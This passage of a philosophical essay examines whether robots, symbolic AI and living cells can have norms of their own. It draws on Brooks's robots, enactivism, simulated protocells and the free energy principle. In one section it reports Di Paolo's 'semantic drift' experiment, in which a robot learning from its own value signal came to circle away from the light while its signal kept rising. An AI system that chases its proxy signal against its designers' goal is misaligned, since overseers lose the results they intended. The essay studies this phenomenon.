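A defender of the common root could say that symbolic AI lacks a point of view from which things matter, and that a goal added by an engineer doesn't provide one. This lack might connect the Chinese room with the grounding and value problems. It explains the broad frame problem less well, because birds presumably have a point of view and still fail to notice windows.

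Searle's view that understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain also makes Hume's law less important to the diagnosis. He compares asking whether other materials could produce understanding to asking whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. If he is right, the room lacks a certain kind of physical process, and that process could produce understanding even if no list of facts about it entailed an ought.

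## Robots with bodies and built-in values

If symbolic AI is missing a physical process rather than another statement, engineers might do better to start with a machine's body than with its stored knowledge. Researchers in embodied AI take this approach, building robots whose behaviour arises from the interaction of body, controller and surroundings. Some of these robots store no statements about the world, so they have no factual premises for Hume's law to apply to.

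### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, began building the best-known robots of this kind in the 1980s. A typical mobile robot of the time used its sensors to update a description of the room, planned a route from that description and then moved. If someone shifted a chair while the robot was planning, the description was wrong. Brooks wanted his robots to keep checking their sensors instead. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) quotes Brooks's slogan that "the best model of the world is the world itself".

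Brooks's robot Allen had a ring of sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing echoes. Its controller was a stack of layers, and the bottom layer kept it from hitting things. One module in that layer treated every echo as a push away from the object that caused it, with nearer objects pushing harder, and added the pushes together. If the combined push was strong enough, other modules turned the robot in the direction of the push and drove it forward. A separate module monitored the space directly ahead and stopped the motors if something was too close.

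The next layer picked a new random direction every few seconds. It combined this direction with the total push and sent the result to the motors in place of the bottom layer's command, so Allen wandered without bumping into things. A third layer looked for distant places and steered the robot towards them instead of letting it wander at random.

Suppose Allen is heading down a corridor when a woman steps in front of it. The echo from that direction returns sooner, the push away from her grows, and Allen swerves. Once she has gone, the push disappears and Allen turns back towards the end of the corridor. Allen does this without storing a statement that someone is in the way or deducing that it should avoid her.

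*Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study that shares its title with Brooks's most famous paper, quotes his later explanation that he rejected "explicit representations of goals within the machine" but allowed partial models of the world. Allen is therefore very different from STRIPS, whose goal is a line that anyone can find and delete. Allen still has goals in the ordinary sense, since its processes serve to keep it clear of obstacles. An engineer built in that goal by making echoes repel Allen, and reversing the sign would make the same circuit drive it into obstacles, including people.

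Brooks thought his robots could handle the frame problem because they had no internal description to go out of date. Dreyfus replies that the robots "finesse rather than solve" it. Like ants, they respond only to a few fixed features, which their builders selected, so they never have to work out what else might be relevant. Brooks's robot Allen, for example, doesn't have to work out whether a puddle matters, because its sonar can't detect puddles. Dreyfus makes the same complaint about Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that plays a video game in which penguins kick blocks of ice. Pengi identifies a block by the part it plays in the action rather than by its properties, an idea Agre took from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. But its programmers had decided in advance everything that could matter in the game.

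### Fungus eaters and the value principle

A robot that avoids collisions will still stop when its battery runs out. *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter of Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier's textbook *Understanding Intelligence* (1999), introduces this problem with the "fungus eater", a robot that the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda imagined in 1961. It collects uranium ore on a planet too far away for remote control. It feeds on a local fungus, and everything it does, including thinking, uses energy. If its store of fungus runs out, it dies, so it has to decide when to stop collecting ore and look for food.

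Pfeifer and Scheier call a robot self-sufficient if it can avoid deficits it could never make up. Their example is a robot that collects empty drink cans and recharges at a station. If it charges too rarely, its battery runs flat, and if it spends too long at the charger, the cans pile up until it could not clear them even by working in all its spare time. Their definition treats both as deficits, but a flat battery stops the robot, while the pile of cans is a problem only for the people in the building.

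Pfeifer and his colleagues later turned their experience into a set of design principles. Froese and Ziemke list thirteen of them. One recommends studying complete, self-sufficient robots instead of isolated abilities. Another, "cheap design", recommends relying on physics where possible, as in some walking machines that need no electronic control.

Under the *value principle*, a designer motivates a robot by giving it feedback on its actions so that it can learn which ones to repeat. For example, a robot arm might start by moving at random. Whenever its hand comes near an object, a built-in signal strengthens the connections that produced the movement, and the arm gradually learns to reach. The designer doesn't have to know which movements will work, but does have to decide that getting close to the object is good. The biologist Gerald Edelman proposed that brains contain similar value systems,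 shaped by evolution and in place before birth.

### A robot that looks for its charger

Suppose the can collector has a battery gauge and a light sensor, and its charger has a bright lamp on top. Its engineer gives it this rule:

```
If the battery is below 30%:  turn towards the brightest light and drive.
Otherwise:                    collect cans.
```

The battery loses one percentage point a minute, and the longest trip back to the charger takes 20 minutes. These facts imply that a threshold below 20% will sometimes leave the robot stuck in a corridor, but they don't determine how far above 20% the threshold should be. At 30%, the robot collects cans for 70 minutes on a full battery and has some power to spare if someone blocks its way. At 22%, it collects for 78 minutes but runs flat more often. Whether the extra eight minutes are worth it depends on how much the owner minds the cans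 and how much he minds carrying the robot to its charger. The engineer chose 30% with the owner's preferences in mind.

It is harder to say what is at stake for the robot. If its battery runs out, its parts and program remain intact, and it will carry on as before once someone charges it. A mouse that runs out of energy dies. Froese and Ziemke take this point from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who observed that a machine exists whether or not it is running, while an organism has to keep going to exist.

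The engineer could let the robot find its own threshold, in the spirit of the value principle. Suppose the robot raises the threshold by 5 points whenever it runs flat on the way to the charger, and lowers it by 1 point whenever it arrives safely. A higher threshold makes running flat less likely, so the threshold will hover around the level at which the two adjustments cancel out. If p is the proportion of trips on which the robot runs flat, this happens when:

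```
5 × p  =  1 × (1 − p),   so   p = 1/6
```

The robot sets this threshold itself, and the threshold will be higher in a building with longer corridors. But in any building, the robot's battery will run out on about one trip in six. The engineer set that rate, perhaps without realising it, when she chose the numbers 5 and 1. If she changes the 5 to 19, the rate falls to one in twenty.

### A value signal that changes its meaning

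Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007) argue in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind* that a value system may stop tracking what its designer cares about. They describe a simulated robot with two wheels and two on/off light sensors. The experimenters used artificial evolution, repeatedly copying and varying the controllers that were best at driving the robot to a light and producing a signal of how well the approach was going.

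The signal was surprisingly accurate, but it rose when the left sensor was on and fell when the right one was on. This makes sense only given how the robot moved. It turned right until both sensors detected the light, then approached as the light moved in and out of the right sensor's range. Finally, it circled the light closely with only the left sensor on, so that reading was a good sign that it had arrived.

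The experimenters then used the signal to teach the robot, by letting the connections between its sensors and motors change in whatever way increased the signal. The robot soon got worse at finding the light and ended up avoiding it in a large circle, because this increased the signal more than approaching the light did. Di Paolo and colleagues call this *semantic drift*, in which the signal changes the behaviour and the new behaviour changes what the signal indicates.

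The experiment shows that a signal can measure success accurately and still be a poor guide for learning. It doesn't show that every value system will drift, and Di Paolo and colleagues accept that some robots with rigid wiring and limited behaviour have avoided the problem. A battery gauge, for instance, measures charge however the robot moves. Whether the robot in the experiment got worse also depends on the standard used. It had improved according to the signal, like Eurisko's heuristic that gained credit for other heuristics' discoveries. It had got worse only by the experimenters' standard, which was to reach the light.

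Di Paolo and colleagues prefer a design without a separate value system. In another simulation, each artificial neuron adjusted its connections whenever its activity left a target range. Artificial evolution selected for networks that kept their neurons in range and also approached lights. When the experimenters swapped the left and right sensors, the robot at first drove away from the light but gradually learned to approach it again, although no robot had experienced such a swap during evolution. However, the link between staying in range and approaching lights came from the experimenters' selection. If they had selected for avoiding lights, the same mechanism might well have restored avoidance.

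### Why sensing and moving are not enough

Allen and the can collector both have a closed sensorimotor loop, in which their movements change what their sensors detect, which in turn changes their movements. Froese and Ziemke think such a loop is necessary for purposeful behaviour but not sufficient. A thermostat also has one, and the computer scientist Stan Franklin spoke of its "concern" about what to do next. Froese and Ziemke regard this as a metaphor, because the target temperature is the householder's.

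They don't think a value system changes this, since it only makes the connection between sensors and motors more complicated. One of their examples is a robot by the researcher Domenico Parisi that has one input for hunger and another for thirst. These inputs help determine what the robot does, but the names "hunger" and "thirst" are for the people studying it.

The thermostat example is persuasive partly because a thermostat is so simple. A single nerve cell doesn't care about anything either, yet brains are made of nerve cells, so one could argue that concern appears only in sufficiently complex systems. Froese and Ziemke would answer that more wiring of the same kind doesn't give a machine anything to lose. They admit in a note that their alternative view, that meaning depends on having to keep oneself in existence, doesn't follow logically from their argument. They recommend it because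 it makes sense of the difference between organisms and machines.

Dreyfus reaches a similar conclusion through Heidegger, who also inspired his regress argument about relevance. A program that records a hammer's function as hammering still leaves out nails, building and the skill of using a hammer. For Dreyfus, someone at work responds directly to what the situation calls for, rather than experiencing a neutral object and then assigning it a use.

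Dreyfus found a more promising model in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on how rabbits learn smells. In Freeman's account, a hungry rabbit sniffs until it finds food, and its brain strengthens connections according to how well the food satisfied it. When a new smell becomes significant, the patterns of activity for all the other smells also shift. This might explain how things acquire significance without a list of facts about them. But the account begins with an animal that already needs food, so it can't explain why anything matters to the animal to begin with.

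Dreyfus, as quoted by Froese and Ziemke, argued that a program would need "a model of a body very much like ours", together with motivations like ours, before it could learn to act intelligently in our world. He thought such models had no chance of success. This has held up poorly as a prediction about behaviour, because language models without bodies now respond sensibly to a huge range of human situations, although nothing may matter *to* them. Froese and Ziemke add that a model is supposed to explain something, not duplicate it. They want to find the simplest kind of body for which things could matter, which need not resemble a human one.

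### The reply from evolution

Animals did not choose their basic values either. Natural selection favoured mice that looked for food when their energy was low, and a newborn mouse inherits that tendency, much as the can collector comes with a threshold of 30%. If a robot's values are not its own because they came from outside, then a mouse's hunger should not count as its own either.

One possible difference is that the robot's threshold serves somebody else's purpose. Pfeifer and Scheier point out that evolution "designs" animals only metaphorically, because it has no goal, whereas the engineer wants clean floors. But shepherds have bred sheepdogs for their own purposes for centuries, and a sheepdog's urge to herd still seems to be the dog's own. So having a designer with a purpose doesn't obviously disqualify the robot.

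Simulated evolution also depends on a designer. An engineer could generate thousands of simulated can collectors with different thresholds and copy the ones that last longest, but she would still decide that lasting longest counts as success. Froese notes that in such experiments the researcher even decides what counts as an individual for selection.

Di Paolo and colleagues answer the comparison differently, by denying that evolution installs an animal's values. If an inherited mechanism could make something valuable just by marking it as good, they argue, a mutation could replace "food is good" with "poison is good". Poison would then be good for the mutant even as it died, which they find absurd. Poison is bad for an animal because of what it does to the animal's body. They also describe a patient who takes increasing doses of a drug until he depends on an amount that would kill most people.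 The drug has become good for him because his body has changed, not because part of his brain now labels it good.

Di Paolo and colleagues are right that what an animal seeks can differ from what is good for it, as it would for a mouse that craved poison. But the can collector's rule and its needs can differ in the same way. If a programming error made the robot drive away from its charger, it would still need charging to work. The poison example therefore shows why a value signal can't make something good by itself, but not why continuing to function is good for a mouse and not for a robot. To explain that, Di Paolo and colleagues rely on the mouse's autonomy, meaning that its processes keep one another going and would otherwise decay. The can collector's motors and wheels don't depend on its activity in this way.

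### What a body changes in Froese's argument

Allen isn't a symbolic system, so it is not a counterexample to Froese's conclusion. But its wiring gives it goals in the ordinary sense without any inference, and engineers can connect a symbolic program to similar wiring. This weakens the premise that a symbolic system could acquire norms only by deriving them. Froese can still say that these goals aren't the robot's own norms.

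A body also helps with the symbol grounding problem and the frame problem. Sensors can connect a symbol to the things it stands for, as in Steels's experiments with robots that name colours. A robot that can look at the room again has less need to deduce what has stayed the same, although it still has to work out where to look.

None of this requires engineers to give up computing with symbols. In *20 years after the embodied mind*, Müller (2013) separates three claims that people often confuse. He accepts that thought and body are inseparable in humans and other animals, and that well-designed bodies make robots easier to control. He thinks cognition probably does not require a body, unless it turns out to require grounded symbols. In his view, the arguments for embodiment mainly weaken the theory that the mind computes with meaningful representations. A defender of computation can instead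 hold that the mind computes with tokens that mean nothing in themselves, or can keep the symbols and use a body to ground them.

Treating tokens as meaningless is a problem for symbolic AI, which is supposed to store readable statements. Müller illustrates the difficulty with an electronic component that outputs 5 volts if both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 otherwise. The component computes "and" if 5 volts stands for "true", but "or" if 0 volts does. Which one it computes depends on how people use it, so its physical behaviour doesn't settle what its states ought to mean. Putting the component in a robot might narrow the possibilities, because its output would then start or stop a motor. But to say that it had started the motor *wrongly*, we would still need to know what the robot was supposed to do.

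If a robot's symbols can be grounded, it is harder to single out symbolic AI for criticism. Suppose the engineer replaces the can collector's wiring with a program that stores Low(battery) and applies an explicit rule about recharging. The robot still goes to the same charger at the same battery threshold, and it has the same owner. If the goal of recharging wasn't the wired robot's own, it isn't the symbolic robot's own either. If some other kind of body could make the goal a robot's own, Froese would need a further argument to show that storing statements inside that body would change this.

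## The enactive account of how living things come to have norms

By a body, Froese means a living body. According to the enactive approach, mind and value arise from what living things do to keep themselves in existence, and even a single cell does this. The usual example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. It stores no statements and nobody gave it a goal. Still, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) point out in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* that it makes sense to say a bacterium has failed to swim up a sugar gradient.

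### A network that has to keep going

A bacterium uses sugar to build enzymes and a membrane. The enzymes drive the reactions that build both and repair the membrane, which keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this kind of self-production *autopoiesis*. Varela later introduced the broader idea of autonomy, which covers any network of processes that produce and sustain one another, whether or not it builds a physical boundary. An immune system or an ant colony may be autonomous in this sense.

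Such a network is *precarious*, because each process would run down without the others. It therefore has a boundary of viability between the conditions in which it can keep going and those in which it can't. Barandiaran and Egbert imagine a cell that bursts above 57°C because its reactions then produce waste faster than the cell can release it. A cell with slower reactions would have a different limit. Nobody chose the cell's limit, whereas an engineer chose the can collector's battery threshold of 30%.

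A limit on what something can survive is not obviously a norm, since a sandcastle has limits too. The enactive argument for treating the bacterium's limit as a norm draws on Immanuel Kant and Hans Jonas. Kant observed that a tree produces its leaves and the leaves keep the tree alive, so the tree is both cause and effect of itself. It is therefore natural to say that the leaves exist for the sake of the tree. But Kant regarded such purposes as something observers need in order to understand organisms, and doubted that natural science could explain them.

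Jonas thought organisms' purposes were real. An organism constantly replaces its matter, so it doesn't depend on any particular molecules, but it does need a supply of new ones. He called this combination "needful freedom". Unlike a sandcastle, an organism has to keep replacing its matter to exist, so Jonas concluded that continuing to exist is its "intrinsic goal", and that other things can matter to it because they support or threaten its existence.

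In 2002 Andreas Weber and Varela combined these ideas with the theory of autopoiesis. They argued that a self-producing organism has purposes of its own, not just those attributed to it by the people studying it. Sugar is food for a bacterium that can digest it, even though to a chemist it is one molecule among many. Barrett considers this the pivotal step in the enactive account because Weber and Varela interpret self-maintenance as self-affirmation. Barrett questions whether precariousness justifies that interpretation.

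### Degrees of better and worse

Even if self-maintenance provides a norm, it is a crude one, because a bacterium either still produces itself or has stopped. By this norm, everything the bacterium survives is equally good for it, so a bacterium surrounded by sugar is doing no better than one that will starve within the hour. Froese and Ziemke point out that a fatal event has no significance for the bacterium either, because the bacterium no longer exists afterwards.

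In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed a remedy that he called *adaptivity*. A system near its boundary of viability is adaptive if it responds differently depending on whether it is moving towards the boundary or away from it, and if its response reverses, or at least halts, a dangerous trend before the system crosses the boundary.

Bacteria such as *E. coli* do something like this. They alternate between running straight ahead and tumbling, which points them in a random new direction. They tend to keep running while the sugar level rises and to tumble when it falls, so on average they move toward more sugar. Because they respond to the trend, a falling sugar level can count as a change for the worse long before it is fatal. A cell that survives a drought only because it has a thick wall is robust but not adaptive, because it does the same thing whether conditions are improving or getting worse.

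Froese and Ziemke conclude that a system needs autonomy to have purposes of its own, and also needs adaptivity for things in its surroundings to differ in their significance to it. Enactivists call this *sense-making*. Froese and Ziemke don't claim that the two properties are enough to make something an agent. Barandiaran and Moreno add that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem that works somewhat independently of the rest of the metabolism. In *E. coli*, for example, the proteins that control swimming differ from those that digest sugar.

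### A simulated bacterium

Di Paolo's definition doesn't specify how close to the boundary a system has to be, or how to measure a trend. Egbert and Barandiaran (2011) took up measurement in *Quantifying normative behaviour and precariousness in adaptive agency*, and their 2013 paper presents a full model. They wanted the boundary to emerge from the cell's own chemistry, whereas in many earlier models of adaptive behaviour the programmers had stipulated it.

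The simulated cell contains a quantity A, which stands for all the chemicals in its metabolism, and draws on food at a concentration F. The chemicals turn food into more of themselves, but some turn back into food and some decay into waste. With the reaction rates that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, A changes as follows:

```
change in A per unit of time  =  0.5 × F × A²  −  0.075 × A³  −  A
                                 (growth)         (back to food)  (decay)
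```

Suppose F stays at 1.4. If A is 2, the cell gains 2.8 per unit of time and loses 2.6, so it grows. If A is 1.5, it gains about 1.58 and loses about 1.75, so it shrinks. A cell that starts with A above about 1.76 settles at about 7.57, and one that starts below that threshold dies. If F stays below about 1.09, the cell dies however much A it starts with. The modellers didn't set the 1.76 threshold directly, but it follows from rates they picked.

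Barandiaran and Egbert use these results to divide the cell's living states into regions. In the *viable* region, the cell will survive if its surroundings stay as they are. In the *precarious* region, it will die unless the food supply improves. In the *terminal* region, it will die even if the food supply improves, for example because food can't pass through the membrane fast enough.

Some states in the precarious region are worse than others. Two cells with F at 1.0, one with A at 5 and the other with A at 1.5, are both dying. An immediate jump in food to 1.1 would save the first, but the second would need a jump to more than about 1.56. Barandiaran and Egbert's own measure uses a steady increase in food instead of a jump. For each precarious state, they calculate the smallest such increase that would get the cell back to the viable region in time, and they call the resulting map the *normative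 field*.

This field exists even for a cell that can't move. So some states are worse than others even for a cell without adaptivity, which seems to conflict with the claim that degrees come from adaptivity. Di Paolo could reply that these differences exist only for an observer until the cell responds to them.

Barandiaran and Egbert then let the cell swim near a peak of food. It compares the current food level with the level a moment earlier, with a small random error, and runs unless the level seems to have fallen. They call its behaviour *norm-following* if it changes the food supply in the direction that the normative field requires. They trace three typical cells that start at different distances from the peak. One starts in the precarious region, swims the wrong way twice and still ends up viable. Another drifts slightly away from the food, then turns and follows the norm, but too late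 to survive. The third survives. Whether a cell follows its norm therefore does not determine whether it lives.

Barandiaran later applied the same test to the parts of an organism. A bacterium's flagellum is subfunctional if it drives the bacterium up the gradient too slowly, malfunctional if it drives the bacterium down the gradient, and nonfunctional if it doesn't turn at all.

Reversing a cell's rule for swimming shows how the cell differs from earlier programs and robots. A cell that ran when the food concentration was falling and tumbled when it was rising would swim away from the food. The normative field would stay the same, because it depends on the cell's metabolism and not on how the cell swims, so the cell would have become bad at following its norm. If we reversed the sign in Brooks's robot Allen, driving into a wall would not break any norm in the robot.

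This is a problem for an argument against symbolic AI in particular, because the definition of norm-following refers to the effects of the cell's behaviour but not to what controls it. We could replace the controller with a tiny symbolic program that stores Falling(food) and applies a rule to tumble, and the cell would follow the same norm equally well. On this account, an ordinary symbolic program falls short because it has no metabolism.

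Barandiaran and Egbert don't claim their cell is a complete agent. It responds to food but not to the state of its own metabolism, so it would keep climbing the gradient even if more food became harmful. They suggest making its movements depend on A as well, and cite evidence that many species of bacteria adjust their swimming to their metabolism.

They also deny that norms have any causal effect. The norm concerns what *would* happen to the cell under various conditions, so it is not one of the mechanisms that move the cell. *The Challenge of Normativity* (2025), which examines the enactive model alongside two others, sets a stricter test by requiring that a capacity to respond to differences in value guide the organism's behaviour in the present. It is hard to explain how a bacterium could have such a capacity without consciousness or elaborate representations.

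Agmon, Gates and Beer measured viability differently in *Ontogeny and adaptivity in a model protocell* (2015). They repeatedly disturbed a simulated cell and mapped the network of configurations it could move between. They defined a configuration's viability as the expected lifespan of a cell that starts in it. For example, if a disturbance shifts the cell from a configuration with an expected lifespan of 50 steps to one with 80, the change is *locally* adaptive. *Global* adaptivity is a longer-term tendency to become more viable.

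When they analysed a minimal adaptive change, they found that it relied on processes spread across the cell, not on an explicit regulatory mechanism. This may not be a counterexample to Barandiaran and Moreno's requirement of a regulatory subsystem, though it looks like one, because "adaptive" is probably weaker here than in Di Paolo's definition. A disturbance could leave a cell better off by luck, without the cell responding to any trend.

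### From metabolism to habits

If all norms came from metabolism, the enactive account would explain very little of what people care about. A pianist who plays a wrong note, for example, breaks a norm but is no closer to death. Defenders of the account therefore look for other self-sustaining activities, and their main example is habit.

*The Problem of Meaning*, a 2022 paper by Julian Kiverstein, Michael Kirchhoff and Froese, mentions the habits of smoking and drinking morning coffee. A smoker's habit depends on connections in the brain, practised movements and a supply of cigarettes, and these depend on regular smoking. If the smoker stops for long enough, the habit dies out. The habit is therefore precarious in its own way, even though continuing it may harm the body. The paper draws on a 2014 model by Egbert and Barandiaran, which treats habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensing and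 moving.

A toy calculation shows how a habit could have its own boundary of viability. Suppose its strength falls by 10% a day and rises by 5 points whenever the person performs it, which they do only on days when its strength is above 30. At 31, the person performs the habit, and its strength rises to 32.9 and keeps rising towards 50. At 29, the person doesn't perform it, so its strength falls to 26.1 and the habit fades away. The threshold of 30 plays the same role as the simulated cell's 1.76.

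This idea appeals to roboticists because a robot might acquire habits without building its own body. Di Paolo suggested in 2003 that engineers give robots mechanisms for acquiring "a way of life". Situations would then matter to a robot because they helped or hindered the activities that made up that life. Enactivists call this *sensorimotor autonomy*.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper. They think norms in the full sense require a web of habits that depend on one another, so that each can strengthen or undermine the rest, because a habit on its own is more like a parasite than a subject. A pianist's careless fingering, for example, might spoil the next phrase and, if it continues for years, her playing as a whole.

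Barandiaran and Rama also propose requirements for goal-directed behaviour. The agent must start an action in relation to a goal, and adjust the action or change strategy when something interferes. It must also end the action in a way that fits the goal, by recognising success and moving on, persisting, or giving up.

Barandiaran and Rama test the proposal on an error that the psychologist Jean Piaget described. An infant finds a toy at place A several times, then watches an adult hide it at place B, but still reaches for A. They argue that the infant meets all their requirements, and they explain the mistake as a failure of coordination among the infant's own goals and ways of acting. On the main rival theory, associated with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a mechanism fails when it doesn't do what natural selection favoured it for doing. A cell that chemists assembled yesterday would have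 no norms on that theory, because it has no ancestors, but on the enactive theory it could have the same norms as any other cell with its organisation.

The requirements for goal-directed behaviour can't be sufficient for having a goal of one's own, and Barandiaran and Rama present them only as necessary. The can collector sets off for its charger when its battery is low, steers around a chair and stops when it has charged. If its goal is still not its own, that must be because it has no web of self-sustaining activities. The bacterium, by contrast, might not count as goal-directed at all, because it runs and tumbles all the time and it is hard to say when one of its actions has ended.

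Some norms don't seem to be part of any kind of individual self-maintenance. A conversation, for example, can go badly without threatening the speakers' lives or habits. In *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, Mojica therefore separates the criteria for evaluating an interaction from the participants' self-maintenance, but allows that the two may coincide.

### The free energy proposal

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese look for a mathematical description of agents with sensorimotor autonomy in neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle*. The principle starts from the observation that organisms survive by staying within a limited range of states. Fish are usually in water, for example, and people usually aren't. A sensory state is "surprising", in a technical sense, for an organism if organisms of its kind are rarely in that state. Suppose a bacterium detects plenty of sugar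 95% of the time and very little 5% of the time. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of a state's probability, so it is about 0.05 for plenty of sugar and about 3 for very little.

An organism can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. But it can reduce a related quantity called free energy:

```
free energy  =  surprise  +  error in the organism's model
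                             of what caused its sensations
```

The error is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise, and keeping free energy low keeps surprise low. The organism can do this by improving its model or by acting to change what it senses. Acting to reduce free energy is called *active inference*.

Taken this broadly, the principle covers far too much. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam gradually fall into step, and a physicist can describe each as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese call this *mere* active inference. In *adaptive* active inference, a system compares possible sequences of actions and selects the one with the lowest expected free energy. A sequence can have low expected free energy either because it should lead to sensations the system prefers or because it should provide useful information.

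Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese use the example of a bacterium that Alexander Tschantz and colleagues simulated in 2020. It chooses between running and tumbling. When running offers little, it tumbles and learns what tumbling does. It runs again once it expects the sugar level to rise. The simulated bacterium moved at least some way up the sugar gradient. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese infer that minimising expected free energy could serve as an "intrinsic norm" for an artificial agent.

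Free energy probably doesn't supply the norm in this case. The simulated bacterium prefers rising sugar levels, and if the programmers had made it prefer falling ones, the same calculation would have sent it down the gradient. The preference has the same role as Pearl's desirability ranking. A defender can plausibly answer that a real organism's preferences come from the states that keep it alive, but then the norm comes from the metabolism, and free energy is a way to track it.

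*The Problem of Meaning* replies at length to two objections. In one, Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer argue that a system that always returns to the same steady state keeps no trace of its past, while organisms change permanently as they develop, learn and form habits. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese answer that an agent has to explore as well as exploit what it knows, and can do this only if its internal dynamics keep reorganising instead of settling. They acknowledge that formal models of such agents do not yet exist.

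The other objection is more technical. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues showed that, in simple systems with random disturbances, the mathematics of the principle applies only if the agent and its environment influence each other symmetrically. Adaptivity requires an asymmetry, because only the bacterium regulates the relation between itself and the sugar. The reply is that the equations are idealisations, which a real system can violate for a while and still conform to on average.

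Scientists do use idealisations in this way, but whether one is harmless depends on what it leaves out. An engineer can ignore friction when she calculates a satellite's orbit, but not when she designs brakes. If the asymmetry is part of what makes something an agent, a model that averages it away might predict the agent's behaviour well without explaining its agency.

Kathryn Nave raises a related worry about boundaries. In these models, the boundary between organism and environment is a set of variables that separates the two statistically, and a modeller has to know what belongs to the organism before choosing the variables. A cell, by contrast, produces its own membrane. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese suggest giving every process in the network its own boundary, with each process keeping others within the states they need, but they only sketch how this would work.

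They also mention an objection that Froese himself made with Shigeru Taguchi in 2019. If a simulation is fully deterministic, its rules fix everything the agent does, so the meaning of a situation can't make a difference. Froese and Taguchi concluded that agents need some indeterminacy. It isn't obvious how that would help, since a random choice is no more responsive to meaning than a determined one.

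### The hard problem of enactive AI

Froese and Ziemke turned the requirements of autonomy and adaptivity into design principles for machines. An artificial agent should regulate its interactions in relation to a viability constraint and be capable of "generating its own systemic identity at some level of description". They call building an agent that can generate its own identity the hard problem of enactive AI.

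The enactive account is hard to apply to robots because it seems to rule out the usual ways of making them. An engineer who assembles a robot has already determined what the robot is. Artificial evolution doesn't avoid this, since the experimenter still decides what counts as an individual. The engineer would have to design an environment in which an agent forms by itself, and which also leads that agent to behave as desired. A system that exists only while it works will also fall apart when its energy runs out, and few owners would want a robot that does this.

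Paul Bourgine and John Stewart defined cognition in a way that would allow researchers to build only the adaptivity and leave the hard problem aside. In their example, a robot on a table counts as cognitive as long as it keeps moving without falling off the edge. Froese and Ziemke respond by adding another constraint, that the robot must stay on one side of the table. The robot would then stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, although crossing makes no difference to the robot.

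Some programs in the symbolic tradition have a module that detects disturbances, assesses them and adjusts the rest of the program. This resembles adaptivity, and it can make a program more robust. Froese and Ziemke object that it only moves the brittleness into the module, which can also break down. A self-producing system would maintain its regulating mechanism along with everything else. This is an advantage in robustness, though, and a symbolic program could presumably get some of it by adding a second module to monitor the first.

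In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) assess how far current AI is from this kind of autonomy. They ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether its standards come from the system itself. A symbolic planner checks its results against conditions that somebody specified in advance. In supervised learning, people provide the correct answers. Rafiee and Sutton find reinforcement learning, which Sutton helped found, closer to the enactive picture because the agent gathers its own experience and adapts to feedback. But they say that key elements are still absent or weakly developed.

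They also write that language models can't evaluate their own outputs without an external signal. This claim is too strong for current systems, which often find and correct mistakes in their own reasoning. But a model that corrects its own proof is still applying a standard of correctness it acquired from people and training, and its existence doesn't depend on getting the proof right.

The simulated cells come closer in one respect, because their boundary of viability arises from their own chemistry. But when A reaches zero, the computer keeps running. Enactivists disagree about whether a simulation of an autonomous system could itself be autonomous, and Froese and Ziemke treat simulations as tools for thinking, not as agents. Researchers who try to make cells from real chemicals avoid this dispute, and Froese and Ziemke expect that research to help with the hard problem.

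Some enactivists have also begun to question the standard itself. Reynolds and Baedke (2025) argue that enactivists should moderate their commitment to autopoietic theory, partly because they may need the more reductive kinds of biological explanation they have usually avoided. If self-production became less important, machines might more easily qualify as agents, but enactivists would need another explanation of why a bacterium's norms are its own. *Beyond Control* (2026) reports that some researchers regard purposes as the core of the enactive approach, while others expect mathematical analysis of dynamical systems to replace all talk of purposes. On the second view, the bacterium's purpose explains nothing further once equations describe how A changes and how the bacterium swims.

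## Whether the enactive account gets from facts to norms

"This bacterium will die unless it takes in sugar" is a factual claim that a biologist could test by removing the sugar. It doesn't entail that the bacterium ought to take in sugar. The proof about the drowning child also applies to facts about enzymes, membranes and starvation. So if Hume's law is a problem for a program that has to get its goals from facts, it looks like a problem for the enactive account too.

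Enactivists conclude from facts about a bacterium's metabolism that it has a norm of its own, and they need to justify that step. They can reply that the bacterium swims without inferring anything, so Hume's objection to inferring norms from facts doesn't apply to it, but the objection still applies to their own inference.

The enactive account would get from facts to norms if it added a bridge principle, such as that every living thing ought to do what keeps it alive. But as a hand forms in the womb, the cells between the fingers normally die, and if they survived, the child would have webbed fingers. It would be odd to say that those cells ought to have saved themselves. An enactivist could say that a surviving cell does well as a cell but badly as a part of the child, but then every "ought" is relative to some self-maintaining system.

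Another option is to define "good for the bacterium" as "helps to keep the bacterium alive". The facts then entail that sugar is good for it, but this conclusion only restates what sugar does. It doesn't imply that anyone is at fault if the bacterium dies.

### Succeeding and acting correctly

Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo-García (2018), in *Naturalism, non-factualism, and normative situated behaviour*, accuse enactivists of a form of the is-ought fallacy. They think both enactivists and their reductionist rivals, who identify mental states with states of the nervous system, treat whether an organism is following a norm as a matter of scientific fact, like its weight.

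Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo-García distinguish succeeding from acting correctly. A pupil who uses the wrong formula and then makes a slip that cancels the error gets the right answer without working correctly. A surgeon may do everything correctly and still lose the patient. Surviving is a kind of success, so even if swimming towards sugar keeps a bacterium alive, it may not be the correct thing to do.

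Barandiaran and Egbert's model seems to allow for this distinction, since one simulated cell swims the wrong way and survives, while another follows its norm and dies. But in the model, following the norm means changing the food supply in the direction that survival requires. This is like judging a chess player by whether each move improves her chances of winning, which separates good moves from lucky results but doesn't establish whether the moves are legal.

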